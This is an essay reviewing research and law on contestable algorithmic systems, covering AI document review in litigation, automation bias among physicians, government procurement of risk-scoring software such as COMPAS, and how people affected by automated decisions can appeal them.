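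In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (July 2026), LinkedIn disclosed that the generative AI review tool aiR was making the final decisions about which documents were responsive, while people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs, subscribers who accuse LinkedIn of monopolising a market, asked for the estimated number of missed documents, the error rate and the number of human reviewers, but the judge refused. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) explain in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that the court treated the tool like any other review method and required the plaintiffs to point to a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence of missing documents to obtain the figures that would show whether any are missing.

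Other litigants have obtained more. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, which Minerva26 contrasts with *Schulte*, the parties agreed in advance to disclose their prompts, validation results and elusion rates. If one side filtered the documents twice, the other could sample what the filters had excluded. According to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, a court went further in a 2025 case about sexual assaults on Uber passengers. It let Uber inspect samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity, see which items their lawyers had marked responsive and dispute those decisions. Both arrangements let the side that wants to find mistakes challenge the review. Mulligan and her co-authors concentrate on the professional who uses the system, but in litigation the opponent may be the better person to contest it.

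Human reviewers also make mistakes. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a law firm's test on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 responsive. The junior lawyers who reviewed the same collection had rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the lawyers had accepted. In the invented example, reviewers who remove 2,000 wrong documents might also remove many of the 4,000 right ones.

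The law firm had reported 88% recall for aiR and 64% for Relativity's older machine-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman object that junior lawyers had filtered only the older tool's results. With that filter applied to both, recall was 64% for the older tool and about 60% for aiR. Without it, recall was 97% for the older tool and 88% for aiR, although the older tool would then have required a great deal of human labelling. This was a single case with few responsive documents in the expert's sample, and Cormack and Grossman developed and trademarked a rival method. Their analysis still shows how much reported recall can depend on the review process around a tool. They also found only two workable cut-offs in aiR and no principled way to choose between them, so a lawyer using it would have much less control over the threshold than Mulligan and her co-authors recommend.

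Some designers are trying to make it easier to notice what a model has passed over. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) showed prototypes to 22 legal professionals. One prototype fades the less important words in a text instead of summarizing it, so a reader who disagrees with the model's choices can still read every word. The researchers asked whether and how participants would use such tools, not whether the tools would help them catch errors under a deadline.

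### Doctors and the effect of liability

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical software that health professionals can review from device regulation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals. The Food and Drug Administration recommends that developers describe in plain language the logic and data behind a recommendation. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on the exemption and relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

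The exemption depends on what doctors are able to review, but a recent trial gives reason to doubt that they do review it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They were free to use or ignore advice from ChatGPT and could also consult conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the group given unaltered advice.

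These physicians had the training, the freedom to disagree and other sources to check, yet bad advice still made their diagnoses worse. The trial used written cases rather than real patients, and it did not test an interface that prompted doctors to challenge the advice. It also measured only the harm from following bad advice. A design that made doctors more suspicious could lead them to reject good advice more often, so a fair test would have to count both bad advice followed and good advice rejected.

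Mulligan and her co-authors see liability as another way to encourage attention, and cite the pilots' negligence in *Aetna v. Jeppesen*, the flight-chart case. One lawyer in Lurie and Mulligan's study reasoned this way, and worried more about software than about a junior contract lawyer because a senior lawyer can blame the contract lawyer, but not the software, for a mistake. Lurie and Mulligan treat this interviewee as an exception. A plane crash brings investigators who will find out what the pilots overlooked, whereas a relevant document left among the 94,000 unread ones will probably never lead to a lawsuit.

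## Contestability for public agencies and people affected by decisions

A defendant whose sentence depends partly on a risk score has a stronger reason to challenge it than the judge who reads it. *Shaping Our Tools* is mostly about people in the judge's position, although Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli hope that designers, the public and decision subjects (the people a decision is about) will take part too. The summary on the publisher's website mentions only decision subjects as challengers, calling a system contestable if "those subject to algorithmic decisions can engage with and challenge" it.

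This difference is hard to see in the chapter's model for contestable design. As Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) point out in *Conceptualising Contestability*, the psychotherapists in Hirsch and colleagues' project were both expert users and decision subjects, because the software they used also assessed them. A defendant or a benefits claimant usually never sees the software and may not know it exists.

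### When a purchase sets policy

In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor at Berkeley, apply contestability to government. They argue that when an agency buys a machine-learning system, it often buys a set of policies with it. Somebody has to choose what the system predicts, which data it learns from and whether it should err towards false alarms or missed cases. If the agency treats the system like any other purchase, the vendor makes these choices.

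When an American public agency buys software with a policy built into it, that policy largely escapes the checks that apply to other agency policymaking. Under administrative law, agencies should use expertise, give reasons and let the public take part when they make policy, and courts can overturn decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". Procurement rules instead promote good prices, fair bidding and competition, and generally only losing bidders can challenge a contract.

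The article opens with *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, in which a defendant challenged the use of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program, at sentencing. Wisconsin judges may not treat gender as a sentencing factor, but no court could determine how COMPAS used it. The state said that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment, then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. If so, a man and a woman with identical answers could receive different ratings, since a score that is ordinary among men may be unusually high among women. The vendor's guide for practitioners listed separate male and female subgroups but did not mention norming.

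In 2017 the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government at the Supreme Court, conceded that the use of gender in such assessments was "a serious constitutional question". The Solicitor General still advised the justices not to take the case, because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The justices declined the case, so the software may have escaped review because its workings were obscure.

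Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin officials had deliberated about gender when they bought COMPAS, and they infer that the vendor decided how the tool would treat it. Officials may have discussed it without leaving a record, but other agencies have also known little about the algorithms they use. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most of the agencies had no record of which problem the software should solve or how to measure its success.

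Mulligan and Bamberger want public debate about only some software purchases. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* sets out the two questions they borrow from administrative law to identify them: does a choice limit the agency's future discretion, and do legal consequences follow from it? A payroll program would normally not meet this test, but a model that selects benefit claims for investigation could. If a system met the test, the agency would have to justify its goal, the outcome it predicts and the type of model. Central teams of technical experts would advise agencies, which would publish assessments of a system's likely effects. Mulligan and Bamberger also suggest simulations for the public, such as one that would let people switch between definitions of fairness in a program like COMPAS and see the political consequences.

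### Design requirements for agency software

Mulligan and Bamberger also make demands on a system's design, because public reasoning before a purchase does not settle how officials will use the system afterwards. Their most basic demand is that the system expose the values built into it. Judges who use COMPAS should know how it treats gender. HunchLab, a predictive policing program, lets each community decide how much more important it is to stop a murder than a burglary. Staff who use Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service, should be able to see its confidence threshold and change it easily.

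Visible settings do little if nobody thinks about them, and people pay attention unevenly. In research that Mulligan and Bamberger cite, radiologists closely checked the mammograms that software had marked as positive for cancer and caught many false alarms. They rarely inspected the ones marked as normal, so they missed nearly all of the cancers the software missed. Catching false alarms also encouraged them to believe that the software seldom missed anything. The lawyers who read only the flagged documents likewise had no way to catch documents the software had wrongly left unflagged.

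Designers should therefore build in prompts for human engagement. One method is to hand an automated task back to a person for a while, which experiments have found reduces complacency. Another is to show how uncertain the system's output is. In a study of bus-arrival predictions, some riders said that seeing the uncertainty would make them feel more responsible for missing the bus, because they could no longer just blame the app. Deciding a benefits claim is very different from missing a bus, and agencies would need to test these methods on staff with full caseloads.

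Finally, Mulligan and Bamberger demand that systems leave room for disagreement about social and political values. Fairness could mean that a risk score produces equal rates of false alarms among Black and white defendants, or that a "high risk" label is equally reliable for both groups. Mulligan and Bamberger warn against building one such definition permanently into software. They want designers to keep these choices adjustable, so that debate can continue and different places can make their own choices.

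Adjustable settings could recreate the problem the article begins with. A police department that doubles the weight on burglary has changed its policy, and residents may know no more about it than if the vendor had made the change. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing the range of settings staff may use and recording every change. These design demands also give the people affected little direct power. Mulligan and Bamberger recognise that fairness often depends on letting people take part in decisions about them, but the controls they describe are for officials.

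### From expert users to decision subjects

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) soon gave decision subjects a larger role. In November 2019 Mulligan, Kluttz and Hirsch organised a workshop with Kristen Vaccaro and Karrie Karahalios at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, in Austin, Texas. In their proposal, *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems* (Vaccaro et al., 2019), they argue that contestable design can help decision subjects see a system as legitimate. They also expected that it would be hard to protect intellectual property and stop people from gaming the system. Gaming is a bigger worry with decision subjects than with professionals, since a loan applicant has more to gain from tricking a model than a doctor does.

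Vaccaro and Karahalios later applied the idea to social media, where users contest the removal of their posts. In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) asked participants to design better ways to contest these decisions. The designs suggested a need for representation, better communication and more compassion. This changes Mulligan's argument considerably, because none of the three is a way to control the model.

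Most organisations also seem to think of contestability as an appeal. In 2019 the Australian government proposed an AI ethics framework with contestability as one of its eight principles, the first such framework to include it. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 public submissions that mentioned contesting decisions, appeals or remedies. Most favoured existing procedures for challenging human decisions, such as internal complaints, ombudsmen and courts. Few considered challenges inside the system, though some health organisations discussed how clinicians could dispute an AI's output, which is close to what Mulligan and her co-authors propose. The submissions came mostly from academia and business, so they provide little evidence of what the people most exposed to algorithmic decisions want.

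Lyons and colleagues describe Mulligan and Kluttz's proposal as one for expert users and treat it as one of several conceptions of contestability. They suggest extending it by giving decision subjects an interface too. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) is more cautious, holding that it may be inappropriate for decision subjects to interact with a system, depending on the decision. For example, a court could hardly let defendants set the thresholds for their own risk scores. The paper also holds that designers should aim to give decision subjects the information and procedures for an appeal.

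A 2022 framework by Kars Alfrink and colleagues brings these approaches together. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui (2025), in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, consider it the most systematic account of contestability across a system's whole life. Its five features serve different people:

| Feature | Who mainly uses it |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | Developers, to limit what the system can do alone |
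| Interactive control over decisions | Professionals and officials, to correct or override the system |
| Explanations of the system's behaviour | Decision subjects, to understand a decision |
| Requests for human review and intervention | Decision subjects and their representatives |
| Tools for outside scrutiny | Decision subjects and independent groups |

Alfrink and colleagues add six practices for developers. Developers should set safeguards before work begins, check quality during development and again after deployment, reduce risks (for example, by training users), and accept third-party oversight. They should also take an "agonistic" approach, which means letting people with conflicting interests argue about how the model represents them.

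The framework adopts Mulligan's argument but narrows its scope. Interactive control is the feature closest to contestable design for professionals, and Alfrink and colleagues cite Kluttz and Mulligan for the idea that a decision can result from negotiation between user and system. The framework also includes appeals in contestable design, whereas Mulligan and her co-authors regard them as activities outside the system. Much of the literature behind the framework has not been tested empirically, so the framework is more useful as a list of things to try than as proof that they work.

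Hirsbrunner and colleagues think this research focuses too much on features and too little on people's motives for contesting, the law and whether an organisation's culture is open to criticism. The lawyers who had some control over their document-sorting software but little curiosity about it illustrate this concern.

*From Stem to Stern* (2024), written for a later CSCW workshop, cites Mulligan and Bamberger more loosely, for the general idea that AI can become more accountable by learning from feedback and contestation. It distinguishes legal scholars, who propose rights to contest, from design researchers, who try to make systems contestable.

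### What a legal right adds

The main legal counterpart to contestable design is *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban. As Hirsbrunner and colleagues explain, Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest decisions in two ways. The first is whether the right is set out as a rule, which fixes details such as the deadline for an agency's reply in advance, or as a standard, which leaves them to later decision-makers. The second is whether the right is purely procedural or also includes substantive grounds for winning. For example, a purely procedural right could entitle a claimant to a hearing within thirty days, while a right with substantive grounds could entitle the claimant to a hearing and to the reversal of any decision based on false data.

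Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a standard in this sense. Lyons and colleagues note that it gives people the right to contest certain decisions but does not specify how anyone should review them. It also covers only solely automated decisions. It therefore excludes decisions made by a doctor or judge after weighing a system's advice, which is the situation Mulligan and her co-authors write about.

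Software that is meant only to advise can in effect make the decision. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) imagine a loan officer who may approve only applicants with a credit score above 580. The officer signs the refusal when an applicant falls short, but the score determines it. Landau and colleagues therefore want people to be able to contest decisions that software merely supports.

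A legal right and a contestable design can each fail without the other. A claimant with a right to a hearing cannot use it well if nobody kept the data behind the decision. Even with an excellent interface for correcting records, a caseworker can ignore a complaint unless the claimant has a legal right to an answer from the agency.

### Recommendations for government systems

Landau and colleagues tried to combine the two after a January 2024 workshop for officials, technologists, lawyers and advocates. Leading AI developers did not attend, despite repeated invitations. Several of the organisers' 17 recommendations are about choices an agency has to make before it buys anything. It should consider whether to automate the decision at all, choose technology that the people affected can understand, and test the means of contesting decisions on realistic cases. Contracts should require contestability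 and stop vendors from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. The agency must be able to stop using a system if it turns out not to be contestable enough.

Two of the recommendations show how helping professionals differs from helping decision subjects. The first is that a system must be able to produce the same output from the same inputs when someone challenges a past decision. Mulligan and Bamberger want systems that keep learning from their users, but a claimant who appeals in June needs to examine the model used to refuse the claim in March. An agency can reconcile these aims by saving each version of the model and its settings, as Landau and colleagues advise, though this may take considerable work if staff adjust the system often.

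The other recommendation is that software must not replace the criteria in the law. For example, if the law entitles people to medically necessary care, a person who appeals should be able to present evidence of need that the algorithm did not use. Better controls for staff would not secure this, because a model can leave out the relevant fact even when a caseworker can adjust all its settings.

Landau and colleagues thank Mulligan, then at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and two colleagues there for suggestions on organising the workshop. The reading lists for the recommendations and for a short history of due process include Hirsch and Lyons but none of Mulligan's papers. So the resemblance to *Procurement as Policy* is not evidence that it influenced the recommendations.

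Federal guidance has dealt mainly with what happens after a decision. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued a memorandum on AI systems that could affect people's rights. Agencies had to notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, offer human review, a possible remedy and a way to opt out. Landau and colleagues criticised the memo for not making contestability a design requirement. They also warned that vendors could give documentation to an agency while withholding it from the people affected.

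The Trump administration replaced this memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which still tells agencies to provide timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, for "high-impact" AI. Landau and colleagues point out that people cannot enforce the procedures in such a memo themselves. The guidance is therefore weaker than the legal right Kaminski and Urban have in mind, and it is also narrower than contestable design.

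### The cost of an appeal

Professionals who want to challenge a system usually have training, access to the software and a salary while they do it. By contrast, participants in the 2024 workshop said that people who lose health care, food or housing assistance may get a notice that gives no useful reason, and may have only ten days from when the agency sent it to challenge the decision. Arkansas has one legal aid lawyer for every 18,000 eligible people.

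Hearings about home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, can be harder still. One assessment has 286 questions, of which only 60 affect the result. A claimant has to find a wrong answer and show that the question is one of those 60, which is difficult without understanding the algorithm. A judge may consider only whether the inputs were correct and dismiss evidence that the person needs two hours to get out of bed. Correcting an input is useful to a doctor, who can also disregard the output, but it may be the only challenge allowed to this claimant, whose real objection is to the formula.

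According to the workshop summary, fewer than 5% of these appeals succeed, and a successful one usually changes only that case and leaves the system in place. The summary cites no data for the 5% figure and does not name the speakers, so the figure should count as a practitioner's estimate.

Naveena Karusala and colleagues (2024) studied how people contest refusals of housing assistance when no algorithm is involved. They interviewed 44 applicants, staff and intermediaries, such as lawyers and social workers, in the urban north-eastern United States and rural South India. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the project, reports that applicants needed an explanation but often could not act on it because they were afraid or lacked legal knowledge. Human review did not solve the problem, since officials could ignore applicants or find them unconvincing.

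Applicants did benefit from an intermediary who reassured them, helped them write an appeal and made officials respond. This finding shifts attention from what a system allows people to do to who will help them do it. In India, staff of non-governmental organisations went door to door, whereas many American applicants did not know whom to call. The researchers suggest that software could offer to connect applicants with an intermediary. It could also request more information before refusing someone close to the cut-off, which might make an appeal unnecessary.

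Yurrita Semperena (2025) similarly views contestation as cooperative work in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, a dissertation that includes interviews about holiday rentals. Like Mulligan, Yurrita Semperena wants systems to stay open to human intervention throughout their use, but starts from the needs of the people subject to their decisions. Explanations and ways to appeal made decisions seem fairer to participants in a crowdsourced study. But perceived fairness is a limited test, because an agency could provide a polite and clear appeals process that rarely corrects mistakes.

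These barriers also affect what designers can learn from complaints. Landau and colleagues treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of a flawed system. A low rate is much harder to interpret, because people may accept a wrong decision when contesting it is too burdensome.

For four years, Australia's "robo-debt" scheme used an automated system to match welfare payments with tax returns and send debt notices, which pressed people to prove that they did not owe the money. Lyons and colleagues recount that some people had their debts overturned at a tribunal, but the system kept running. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action. Many people who received notices had never contested them.
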